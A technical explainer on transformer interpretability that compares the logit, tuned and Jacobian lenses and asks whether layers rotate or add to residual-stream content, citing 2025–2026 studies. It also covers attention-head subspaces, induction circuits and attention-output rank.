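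Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives much the same explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. He argues that a tiny change doesn't set off the nonlinear steps that produce associated ideas. But the Jacobian lens can still pick up such ideas. If later layers copied $a$ to the "Paris" score without a threshold, that score's derivative with respect to $a$ would be 1 everywhere, and the lens would show "Paris" too.

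Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew what intermediate concept the model should compute.

| Lens | What it does before the readout | Predicting the model's next token | Finding intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | Between the others at most layers | Second |
| Tuned | Applies a trained matrix and constant | Best | Worst |
| Jacobian | Applies an averaged derivative | Worst at most layers | Best |

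The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step factual questions and word associations, and by a larger one on the other four kinds of prompt. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as a correction for changes in representation between layers. But Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current token score only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from including effects on later tokens, and doesn't show that the logit lens was using the wrong coordinates. He adds that Gurnee and colleagues report visibly better readings in earlier layers even with the restricted version.

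### How close middle layers are to the readout

The Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token a vector in the residual stream, the token's row of $W_U J_l$. The logit lens uses the token's row of $W_U$ at every layer. The cosine between the two vectors therefore shows how far the direction that leads the model to output the token differs from the direction the readout uses.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two are nearly perpendicular. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the average cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7, an angle of 45 degrees, and in the last few layers it approaches 1. The final convergence is bound to happen. At a single position, the derivative is

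$$\frac{\partial h_\text{final}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{k \ge l} F_k$$

and the sum shrinks as fewer layers remain. The rapid change in the middle isn't guaranteed in this way, and it suggests that layers not far past the halfway point already share much of the output's coordinate system.

However, a Jacobian lens vector describes how the remaining layers respond to the residual stream, and that response could change from layer to layer while the concept's own vector stays fixed.

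It isn't obvious why middle layers would use output directions, but Nanda offers a hypothesis, without testing it. Many parts of the model need to use the same direction for a given concept, and almost any direction would do. Different training texts would push towards different directions, and these pushes would mostly cancel out. But many of the texts would also push slightly towards the direction that makes the model output the word for that concept, so the model would end up using that direction.

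### J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens identifies a format, which they call J-space, where the model holds a limited set of concepts ready to put into words or use in further reasoning. They compare J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access, but they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

J-space is the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most $k$ lens vectors with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. It isn't a subspace in the ordinary sense. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors may span the entire stream, and J-space is defined by the limit on how many of them can be combined.

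Suppose a plane has three lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and $k = 1$. The vectors span the whole plane, but J-space is only three rays from the origin. It is not a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, and (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) lies on none of the rays. So if a model moves a concept into J-space, the concept still shares its dimensions with everything else.

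### The middle band and its capacity

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens vectors' pairwise similarities at different layers to see where in the model the format applies. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle section and the last few layers. Other measures put the middle block at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The top-ranked words in this block were more likely to persist from one token to the next, while in the last few layers the lens mostly showed the word the model was about to produce.

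Pairwise similarities don't change when all the vectors rotate together, so the blocks don't show whether individual directions stayed the same within the band.

They also tested the start of the band without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the weights. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. A rotation is linear and preserves the proportions of a mixture, so it can't produce such a jump. At least part of the computation at the start of the band must therefore be nonlinear.

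Within the band, a typical activation contained about 25 lens vectors at above-chance strength. Together they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random vectors did. The band held far fewer concepts when they were unrelated. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer of the band, and only one or two did so in any single layer. For lists from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared once the model had read the first few, apparently because the lens was showing the category through its members.

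### How broadly the vectors connect to the weights

If many components use J-space, their weights should align with its vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual directions into the next feed-forward layer and measured the size of the output. The output size for lens vectors rose in the middle band to about ten times that for random directions, while the size for single neurons' output directions stayed close to the random level.

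Part of this follows from how the vectors are constructed. $J_l$ measures how strongly later layers respond to each direction, so its rows favour directions that the next layer amplifies. The evidence from earlier layers avoids this circularity, because $J_l$ doesn't depend on those layers' weights. In those layers too, neurons' output weights matched directions aligned with J-space more strongly than they matched other directions, especially late in the band.

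The researchers also looked for attention heads that accurately copy lens vectors from one token to another. As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the lens vectors, which changed the vectors' relation to the weights but not to one another. The best 1% of heads for the original vectors copied them much more strongly and accurately than the best heads for the rotated vectors copied those. The heads are therefore suited to the lens vectors' particular directions, not just to any set of vectors with the same geometry.

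Disabling those heads disrupted J-space more than it disrupted the output. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens remained, compared with 86% after disabling the same number of random heads. The model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

### Swapping concepts

The interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses these directions. To replace concept $s$ with concept $t$, the researchers put the two lens vectors into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, calculated the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and exchanged them:

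$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed its answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the intermediate concept is a separate step, and that the swaps didn't work only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer.

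The researchers also built directions for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. Only about 10% to 15% of each direction's variance lay in J-space. On 90 questions, they separately swapped the part inside J-space and the part outside it.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
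| The part of the averaged direction in J-space | 61% |
| The part outside J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Most of what a probe could find was therefore outside J-space, yet the later steps depended mainly on the small part inside.

Other components read the same information in a different form. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about which language the passage was in and its choice of a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, but character counts appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the length of a line.

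Swaps worked much less well for some concepts. The researchers made the same swaps in prompts that asked for different facts about a concept, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Swapping one country for another gave the matching answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another never did at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match any single token. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations because its vocabulary consists of single tokens.

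### Replications and criticism

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia from an advance draft, tried many of them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He says they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results are mixed:

- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
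- The similarity blocks were less clean, with four or five partly overlapping bands.
- The tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, and he also counts word association as a success despite low scores.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model.
- On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

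The last result removes the main evidence for a separate intermediate step in Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are already linearly related. He finds the evidence for some shared working memory convincing, but he is not convinced of every detail of its structure and expects some of those details not to generalise to other models. He also sees nothing special about the Jacobian lens as a way of finding this memory, and expects it to produce noisy directions, miss some concepts and give false positives.

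A smaller project, *JLence*, reimplemented the lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobian matched a direct calculation based on small changes to the activations to within 1% to 2%. This confirms the implementation's arithmetic but not the claims about a workspace.

### Turning and adding give the same reading

Oskin's point that decoding a state can't separate turning from adding applies to all three lenses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, one layer added to the plurality difference (1, 0) and turned it into (1, 3), while another rotated it to (0.316, 0.949). If these differences were the whole stream, the Jacobians of the two changes would be

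$$J_\text{add} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\text{rotate} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.316 & -0.949 \\ 0.949 & 0.316 \end{pmatrix}$$

These matrices map (1, 0) to (1, 3) and (0.316, 0.949) respectively. The logit lens, applied after the change, normalises each result. Dividing (1, 3) by its length of 3.16 also gives (0.316, 0.949), so the token scores are identical and the lens can't be used to distinguish the two cases either.

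The matrices differ, but averaging can hide this. If a layer rotates a plane by $\theta$ in half of all contexts and by $-\theta$ in the other half, the average Jacobian on that plane is $\cos\theta$ times the identity. This average shrinks the plane without rotating it, even though the layer rotates it in every context, so researchers have to compare the residual stream itself before and after the layer.

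## Whether layers turn old content or add new content

The most direct way to compare the residual stream at two depths is to fit a rotation. Researchers record the states of many tokens at both depths, find the single rotation that brings the earlier states closest to the later ones, and measure the remaining difference. If layers mostly turn old content, that difference should be small.

In one set of small models, the best-fitting rotation captures about a third of the change in token states over several layers, and a rotation predicts concept directions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93. These results need not conflict, because the first is a share of the change in token states and the second is a share of the variance in the concept directions themselves. An additive layer can produce numbers close to both.

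### Fitting the best rotation

Let each row of a matrix $X$ be one token's state at the earlier layer, and let the same row of $Y$ be that token's state at the later layer. First subtract the average row from each matrix. The Procrustes fit then looks for the orthogonal matrix $R$ that makes $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$. The squared error, added up over all tokens and coordinates, is

$$\|XR - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$$

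Only the last term depends on $R$. To make it as large as possible, take the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$, which splits any matrix into two orthogonal matrices with a non-negative diagonal matrix between them:

$$X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

This $R$ is optimal because the trace equals $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$, where $\sigma_i$ are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ and $Z = V^\top R^\top U$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and $R = UV^\top$ makes every diagonal entry exactly 1. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) applies the same steps to languages instead of layers, rotating a model's activations for other languages onto its activations for English.

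In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin reports the fraction of the layer-to-layer change that the rotation captures. In symbols, the natural reading is

$$R^2_\text{rot} = 1 - \frac{\|Y - XR\|^2}{\|Y - X\|^2}$$

so a score of 0 means that the rotation predicts the later states no better than assuming that nothing moved. He also reports how much of the later state lies at right angles to the rotated earlier state, which he calls new content. That is a share of $Y$ and not of the change, so the two figures needn't add up to 1.

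A pure rotation scores 1, but a pure addition can score above 0. For example, a layer that maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1,\; x_2 + 3x_1)$ adds three times the first coordinate to the second, much like the layer in the plurality example. If the two coordinates vary independently with variance 1, the change has an average squared length of 9. The best rotation turns the plane by 56 degrees and leaves an average squared error of 5.79. It therefore captures $1 - 5.79/9 = 0.36$ of the change, even though the layer erased nothing.

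The fit gives a rotation here because the new content depends linearly on the old. If the layer had added content uncorrelated with the old state, $X^\top Y$ would equal $X^\top X$, and the best-fitting rotation would be the identity.

### Token states in a small model

Oskin trained nine models from scratch, each with the architecture of GPT-2 small, 125 million parameters, and tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix serves as the input embedding and the readout. He trained each on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text, and only the random seed differed between runs. Only five were usable, and his results are averages over those. He screened the runs by how many dimensions their residual streams used as well as by how well they predicted text, so he selected the sample partly on its geometry.

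He fitted rotations over layers 1 to 6, where the state moves away from the readout's directions, and over layers 8 to 11, where the answer usually appears.

| | Additive example | Layers 1–6 | Layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change that a rotation captures | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Share of the final state at right angles to the rotated old state | 41% | 81% | 64% |
| Final length relative to the original | 2.35 | 1.59 | 1.74 |

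Oskin concludes that the model writes its answer instead of turning old content onto the readout. The first row, with a score of 0.38, supports this less than it seems to. A layer that only adds can score about the same, so the score doesn't show that rotation accounts for more than a third of the change. As a control, he inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it with a score of 1.00. The control shows that the method detects a rotation when there is one, but not what score to expect from addition.

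The other two rows are better evidence. A rotation can't lengthen the stream. A rotation with uniform stretching could, but it couldn't produce content at right angles to the rotated state, and such content makes up most of the final state.

Layers can also cancel old content while they add new content. The three figures for each span imply how much of the old state remains in its original place. The growth and the new-content share determine the rotation's error. That error and $R^2_\text{rot}$ determine the size of the change, which gives the overlap between the old and new states. If the shares refer to squared length, about 45% of the old state is still in place after layers 8 to 11, and about 17% after layers 1 to 6. If they refer to plain length, the figures are about 92% and 52%. These are rough estimates from averages over five models, but under either interpretation the early layers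 cancel at least about half of the old content.

Oskin also split the predicted token's score into contributions from each layer's attention block (all heads combined) and each feed-forward layer. The last few feed-forward layers supply almost all of the score, with about a third coming from the final one. Attention and the token's own embedding contribute very little directly. No single write points directly at the answer, and even the last feed-forward layer's write is about 55 degrees away from the final token scores. But the parts that favour the answer add up across layers, while the parts that favour other tokens largely cancel.

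This accounting covers only direct effects. If a head copies a country's name into a position where a later feed-forward layer uses it to write the capital, the accounting attributes the whole effect to the feed-forward layer. The result therefore shows which layers write the answer onto the readout, but not where the information came from.

Oskin tested whether some tokens turn cleanly even if the average token doesn't, by fitting a separate rotation to each of 44 common tokens, using about 700,000 positions in each model. The best candidates were function words and punctuation marks, but a rotation captured only 0.20 of their change on average and 0.50 in the best single case. He concludes, "Rotation is therefore not an operation this network performs". This fairly describes what happens to token states, but his next result shows that it is too broad.

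### Concept directions turn together

A whole set of concept directions in the same models turns by about 29 degrees between neighbouring layers. Oskin fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token states without using the concepts, then applied it to the concept directions. It predicted their positions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, while assuming they hadn't moved gave 0.76. The result was almost identical in every model he measured. On separate text, a single rotation for each pair of layers kept 98% to 99% of this agreement.

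This is the strict test of frame rotation, and the directions pass it to a considerable degree. But the 0.93 and the 0.38 have different denominators. Assuming no motion scores 0.76 here rather than 0, so this $R^2$ must be the share explained of the directions themselves, not of their change. The rotation explains 0.17 of the 0.24 that assuming no motion leaves unexplained, or about 71% of the change. For directions of length 1, an $R^2$ of 0.93 corresponds to an error of about 15 degrees, so the shared rotation roughly halves the 29-degree discrepancy. The remaining movement differs from concept to concept.

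Oskin also checked whether 29 degrees could be an artefact of high-dimensional space. The usual measure of a rotation's size is its distance from no rotation, $\|R - I\|$. If every plane turns by an angle $\theta$, this distance is $\sqrt{2d(1 - \cos\theta)}$, or 13.9 for 29 degrees in 768 dimensions. The distance for a random rotation is about $\sqrt{2d} = 39$, so the 29-degree turn is much smaller than a random one. However, the 13.9 is calculated from the concepts' angle and assumes that the rest of the space turns by the same amount.

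### Why a layer turns them

Oskin traces the turn to each layer's linear response. Write $A$ for the matrix that best predicts a layer's write from the state $h$ it receives, so the state after the layer is roughly $(I + A)h$. Any matrix splits into two parts:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(A - A^\top)$$

The first part is symmetric and, on its own, would stretch or shrink the state along perpendicular axes. If the writes weren't too large, the best-fitting rotation would then be no rotation at all. The second part is antisymmetric and produces the turn. In Oskin's models, its share of $A$ is 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. He describes this as a share of energy, but it must be a ratio of lengths. The two parts of a random matrix have almost equal squared lengths, so the share of energy would be about 0.5 and the ratio of lengths about $\sqrt{0.5}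 = 0.707$.

For comparison, a layer that rotates every plane by $\theta$ has $A = R - I$, and the antisymmetric share of $A$ is $\cos(\theta/2)$.

| Layer's linear response | Antisymmetric share |
|---|---|
| Rotation of every plane by 29 degrees | 0.97 |
| The additive example | 0.71 |
| Random matrix | 0.71 |
| Oskin's models | 0.675–0.687 |
| Pure stretching | 0 |

The additive example has the same share as a random matrix, and so does any neuron that reads along one direction and writes along another at right angles to it. Oskin's layers therefore look much more like layers that write in directions unrelated to those they read than like layers that rotate. The measured directions do move together, but the model needn't have learned to turn them for any purpose. The turn is about what one would expect if nothing kept the reading and writing weights aligned, which Oskin gives as one of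 the causes.

The comparison also suggests a stricter baseline for the $R^2$ of 0.93. With a random response, half of the squared movement comes from the antisymmetric part, so a shared rotation should remove roughly half of the error and raise $R^2$ from 0.76 to about 0.88. The measured value is higher, so the concept directions turn together more than this rough estimate predicts, but the margin is only about 0.05, compared with 0.17 over the baseline with no motion.

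The other cause he identifies is that layers are nonlinear and real states don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under those conditions, the best linear prediction of a layer's write differs from the layer's average derivative, the kind of average the Jacobian lens uses. The cosine between the two was only 0.44 on real states, but 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. Switching to the Gaussian states reduced the antisymmetric part by less than a fifth but changed its direction by about 65 degrees. The nonlinearity therefore affects which way the concepts turn more than how far, so a rotation found in a layer's derivatives may not be the one that concepts undergo in real text.

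### Writes that depend on old content

In *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the layer's input. The map is the same whatever token the model is about to predict, and he thinks it keeps the stream organised. The model has the same architecture and training recipe as those in his August paper, and the perplexities of the successful runs cover the same range, so this is probably not an independent replication of that paper.

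Three quarters is a share of one layer's write, while 64% is a share of the state after several layers, so this finding does not necessarily contradict "the answer is new content". A linear map is also far less restricted than a rotation, since it can stretch, discard and copy. How much of the map counts as rotation depends on the method used to decompose it. The additive example is a shear, yet the Procrustes fit finds a 56-degree rotation in it.

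*Through the Looking Glass* also reports that between the bottom two layers and the top one, a vector added to the stream stays in the coordinates in which the component wrote it. The model uses the same dimensions at every depth, about a quarter of the stream's total. This fits well with layers adding to a concept's representation, which moves the concept's overall direction but leaves its older components readable. A literal rotation of everything by 29 degrees at each layer fits the evidence poorly. The bottom two layers, by contrast, erase the input token's vector and store the token in directions that the readout doesn't use, which agrees with the low overlap across layers 1 to 6. With tied embeddings, a token's input vector is also the direction that predicts the same token again, so moving it early is useful. This may matter less in models with separate input and output embeddings.

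*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximated each layer's update in transformers and state-space models with a map that acts on every token separately. The full update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as this approximation. Where the approximation was worse, the layer changed the model's predictions more, with rank correlations often above 0.7. The small remainder of each update may therefore matter more for the answer than the large, predictable part. The close match isn't evidence for either rotation or addition, because a map that acts on one token at a time can do both.

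Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, use Procrustes fits to remove rotation and isolate what they take to be the actual reasoning. They trained 8-layer models, 256 dimensions wide, to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. At the input, they added a learned vector to each token to mark its role, such as fact, premise or conclusion. The cosine similarity between the models' states and these role vectors fell from layer to layer. When they rotated later states back into the input space, much of the similarity returned.

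Vompa and Tammet interpret this as evidence that nonlinear steps organise the features into separable subspaces while rotations carry those subspaces from layer to layer. The method assumes that logical properties are linearly readable, that deduction itself is nonlinear, and that facts remain facts throughout the network. Even if these assumptions hold, addition could produce the same recovery. In the plurality example, rotating the new difference back by 72 degrees restores a cosine of 1 with the original, although the layer did not rotate anything. Vompa and Tammet fitted the rotations on training data and applied them to validation data, which guards against overfitting but does not distinguish rotation from addition. The fits still make roles easier to follow across layers, whether or not the layers rotate them.

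### Why 0.38 and 0.93 can both be right

| What moves | Span | What $R^2$ is a share of | No motion | Best or shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token states | Layers 1–6 | The change | 0 | 0.33 |
| Token states | Layers 8–11 | The change | 0 | 0.38 |
| Concept directions | One layer | The directions | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Concept directions, rescaled | One layer | The change | 0 | about 0.71 |

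Using the same denominator lowers 0.93 to about 0.71, which closes part of the gap. The longer spans probably explain some of the rest. Two rotations in a row make another rotation, so a longer span would fit just as well if every step were an exact rotation, but errors can build up. If each step kept 93% and the errors were independent, three steps would keep about 80% and five about 70%.

The rest comes from fitting concept directions rather than whole token states. A token's state holds everything the model has computed at that position, and each layer adds much that is unrelated to any particular concept. To find a concept direction, researchers average over many tokens, which cancels most of this unrelated content, and scale the result to length 1, which hides any growth. A layer can therefore fill most of a token's state with new content while moving the concept directions only moderately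 and in a coordinated way.

Vompa and Tammet cite earlier work that found near-perfect Procrustes similarity between neighbouring layers of transformer decoders. Similarity can be this high simply because a layer's write is small compared with the stream. Most of the state then passes through unchanged, so the similarity will be high whether the write rotates, adds or erases content.

### What larger models have shown

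Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, fitted a rotation at every layer transition in six instruction-tuned models as they generated code and translated between languages. The states moved more in the early and late layers than in the middle third. The part that the rotation couldn't explain was largest at the final transition, and larger still when the model wrote in a language other than English. This fits Oskin's account of late additive writes, but the measurements don't involve the readout, so they can't show that the unexplained part carries the answer.

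The rotations were nearly the same size at every depth. This might reflect a steady turn across layers, but a poorly determined fit would produce the same pattern. With fewer tokens than dimensions, $X^\top Y$ does not determine how some directions should rotate, so the algorithm rotates them arbitrarily. The fitted rotation's distance from the identity then approaches $\sqrt{2d}$ at every layer, regardless of what the model does. According to Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli caution that their values may lie at this level. They present their results as descriptions, not causal explanations.

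Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, analysed the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, instead of using a Procrustes fit. Rotation dominated in the early layers, while the late layers' Jacobians were close to symmetric. Eigenvalues can distinguish a true rotation, which has complex eigenvalues, from the additive example, which has only real ones (both equal to 1). The Procrustes fit confuses these two cases. The early layers are therefore the best candidates for real turning in larger models. But a Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes, and in Oskin's models the average Jacobian agreed only loosely with how whole states moved.

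Nobody seems to have repeated Oskin's test of concept directions at this scale with a rotation fitted only to token states. The 29 degrees may not carry over, since Henry found that concept directions changed about five times as fast per layer in GPT-2 small as in Gemma 2 9B. We also don't know how much of a large model's final state is new content along the readout, especially when the input embedding and readout are separate matrices. Any such study would need an additive control, such as a simulated layer that adds a linear function of the old content without erasing it, to show what $R^2$ pure addition produces.

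One check for rotation requires no fitting. A rotation preserves the stream's length, so if a layer rotates the stream and its write is $r$ times as long as the stream, the cosine between the write and the stream must be $-r/2$. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured both the relative length and the cosine in Llama 3.1 70B, though for a different purpose. The relative length of the writes drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers, and the cosine also shifts abruptly at the middle. Smaller writes limit how far the later layers can rotate the stream as a whole, though they could still rotate a single feature.

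## How attention heads move information between subspaces

A fitted rotation compares whole states, so it combines everything that attention heads and feed-forward layers have written. Individual heads are easier to study because we can calculate from a head's OV matrix which directions it reads, which directions it writes to and how strongly it connects them. Researchers have worked out exactly how heads in small models copy content into a new subspace for a later head to read. In pretrained models, they have identified both the head that writes and the head that reads in a few cases.

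### Reading, scaling and writing

The singular value decomposition splits an OV matrix into simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. For each pair, the head multiplies the stream's component along $v_i$ by the gain $s_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. Each head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pairs.

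Suppose a head reads the first two axes of a four-dimensional stream, copying the first axis to the third and the second to the fourth, and multiplies each copy by a gain. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular on the first two axes. If both gains are 2, their copies on the last two axes are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are twice as long and still perpendicular. If the gains are 2 and 0.2, the copies are (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), which are only 11 degrees apart. The head therefore acts like a rotation with scaling on what it copies when the gains are equal, but selects some of the content and compresses the rest when they are unequal.

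In either case, the head adds its copy to the stream at the position it writes to and leaves the original in place.

The eigenvalues of the OV matrix show whether a head writes back to the directions it reads, which the gains don't show. A positive eigenvalue means the head copies content along the same direction, a negative one means it reverses the content, and a complex pair means it rotates content within a plane. In the example above, every eigenvalue is zero because the head writes nothing to the axes it reads.

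Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found both copying and rotation in a tiny model. Its residual stream had eight dimensions, and its vocabulary was six names and two special tokens. The model was given two names, then one of them again, and had to output the name that appeared only once. One layer with two heads solved the task perfectly.

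Adhikari calculated eigenvalues for each head's whole path from the token embeddings to the token scores. One head copied without rotating or reversing, and its output pointed roughly towards the sum of the two names. For the other head, half of the eigenvalues were positive and half were complex with negative real parts, so it copied in some directions and rotated and reversed in others. Its output was closest to the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs strengthens the correct name and largely cancels the wrong one. The second head literally rotates some of the content it copies, but it does not rotate what is already in the stream.

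### The induction circuit, step by step

In the induction circuit, the first head copies each token's identity one position to the right, and the second, the induction head, uses these copies to continue a sequence such as A B C D A with B. After the first head has run, the stream holds two tokens at most positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
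| Token's own embedding | A | B | C | D | A |
| First head's copy | – | A | B | C | D |
| Match between the copy and the final A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second head uses the final A as its query and must attend to the position where the *copied* token is A. The copy therefore needs its own subspace. If the first head wrote it along the same directions as the embeddings, the second head couldn't distinguish "this token is A" from "the previous token was A". It would then also match positions 1 and 5 and would often copy A instead of B.

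Write $t_A$ for the embedding of A. To find the right position, the second head can use a QK matrix that undoes the first head's move:

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} \approx \beta\, \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\dagger}$$

Here $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the match. If the first head has kept the tokens distinct, the score at position 2 is

$$t_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, t_A \approx \beta\,\|t_A\|^2$$

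At positions 3 and 4, the score is $\beta$ times the dot product of $t_A$ with a different token's embedding, which is zero if the embeddings are perpendicular. The second head then attends to position 2, reads B from that token's own embedding, and writes it at position 5, where the output weights can read it.

The circuit can also work when the first head's gains are unequal. If they are 2 and 0.2, the second head can recover the original token by multiplying the two directions by 0.5 and 5, but the factor of 5 also amplifies anything other components have written along the weak direction. The first head therefore has to keep tokens distinguishable, but it doesn't have to rotate them.

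Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this circuit in the weights of a trained model. The model had two layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It read a list of items and their labels, then one of the items again, and had to give that item's label.

They point out that such a model can use only four subspaces. These hold the original embeddings, what the first head copies from the embeddings, what the second head copies from the embeddings, and what the second head copies from the first head's output. But this number follows from the architecture, since content can pass through or bypass each of the two heads, so it would be the same in an untrained model.

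Muşat and colleagues found which of the four subspaces the trained weights use by rewriting the weights in terms of tokens and positions. One simple pattern dominated each layer. The first head attended to the previous position, the second matched its own token against the copy made by the first head, and the output weights read what the second head had written. This description covers the model's behaviour on every possible input, apart from some noise left over from training.

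They also studied a simplified model that stores each head's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the stream. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training changes the weights along only 19 directions. Three of these ended up much larger than the rest, and they correspond to the three steps of the circuit. When the researchers let only those three change, the circuit still formed, slightly sooner than before.

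In a further simplified version of the task, they proved that the first head learns its part last. Before training, this head spreads its attention evenly, so its output already contains a weak copy of the preceding item. That is enough for the second head to start learning to read the copy before the first head has learned what to copy.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the theory to models with more layers and heads. Their proof assumes that every head moves content into its own subspace by a map that preserves lengths and angles, which would make the move a rotation in the strict sense. They justify this assumption by noting that random projections into a very wide stream are nearly perpendicular, not with findings from trained models. They only sketch how the proof might extend to heads that learn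 their own value and output weights.

The induction circuit was tested with ablations in a two-layer model, where learning was concentrated in four directions of the weights. Three of these formed the circuit, which was enough by itself for the model to learn pairs of tokens from the context. The fourth was enough for the model to recall pairs it had memorised in training.

Attention heads in a real model have to share dimensions of the residual stream because there are too few for every head to have a separate subspace. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that each write to 64 dimensions. Separate subspaces would require 9,216 dimensions, which is 12 times the width of its stream.

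### How much of the stream attention writes to

Even together, the heads in a layer don't make full use of the stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the singular values $\sigma_k$ of each set, which show how much the activations vary along each direction, and converted them into an effective rank:

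$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same spread. Two directions with strengths 2 and 2 have an effective rank of 2, while strengths of 2 and 0.2 give 1.36.

| | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
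| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, they removed the activation entirely, restored it one component at a time, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this reversed. The result is causal evidence that the rest of the model makes little use of what attention writes along its weaker directions, but it doesn't show which components read the stronger ones. "Low-dimensional" is relative here, because 39.1% of this model's 4,096 dimensions is about 1,600.

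The pattern held across layers and datasets in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models. It suggests that attention compresses what it copies, as would be expected from heads with unequal gains. Wang and colleagues trace much of the compression to the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions far more than others, and suggest that overlap between different heads' subspaces also contributes.

However, the division of the effect between the values and $W_O$ is partly arbitrary, because a change to a head's output weights can cancel a change to its values. The effective rank of the output doesn't depend on that division, but it depends on the text as well as the weights, so it doesn't directly measure the gains in each head's OV matrix.

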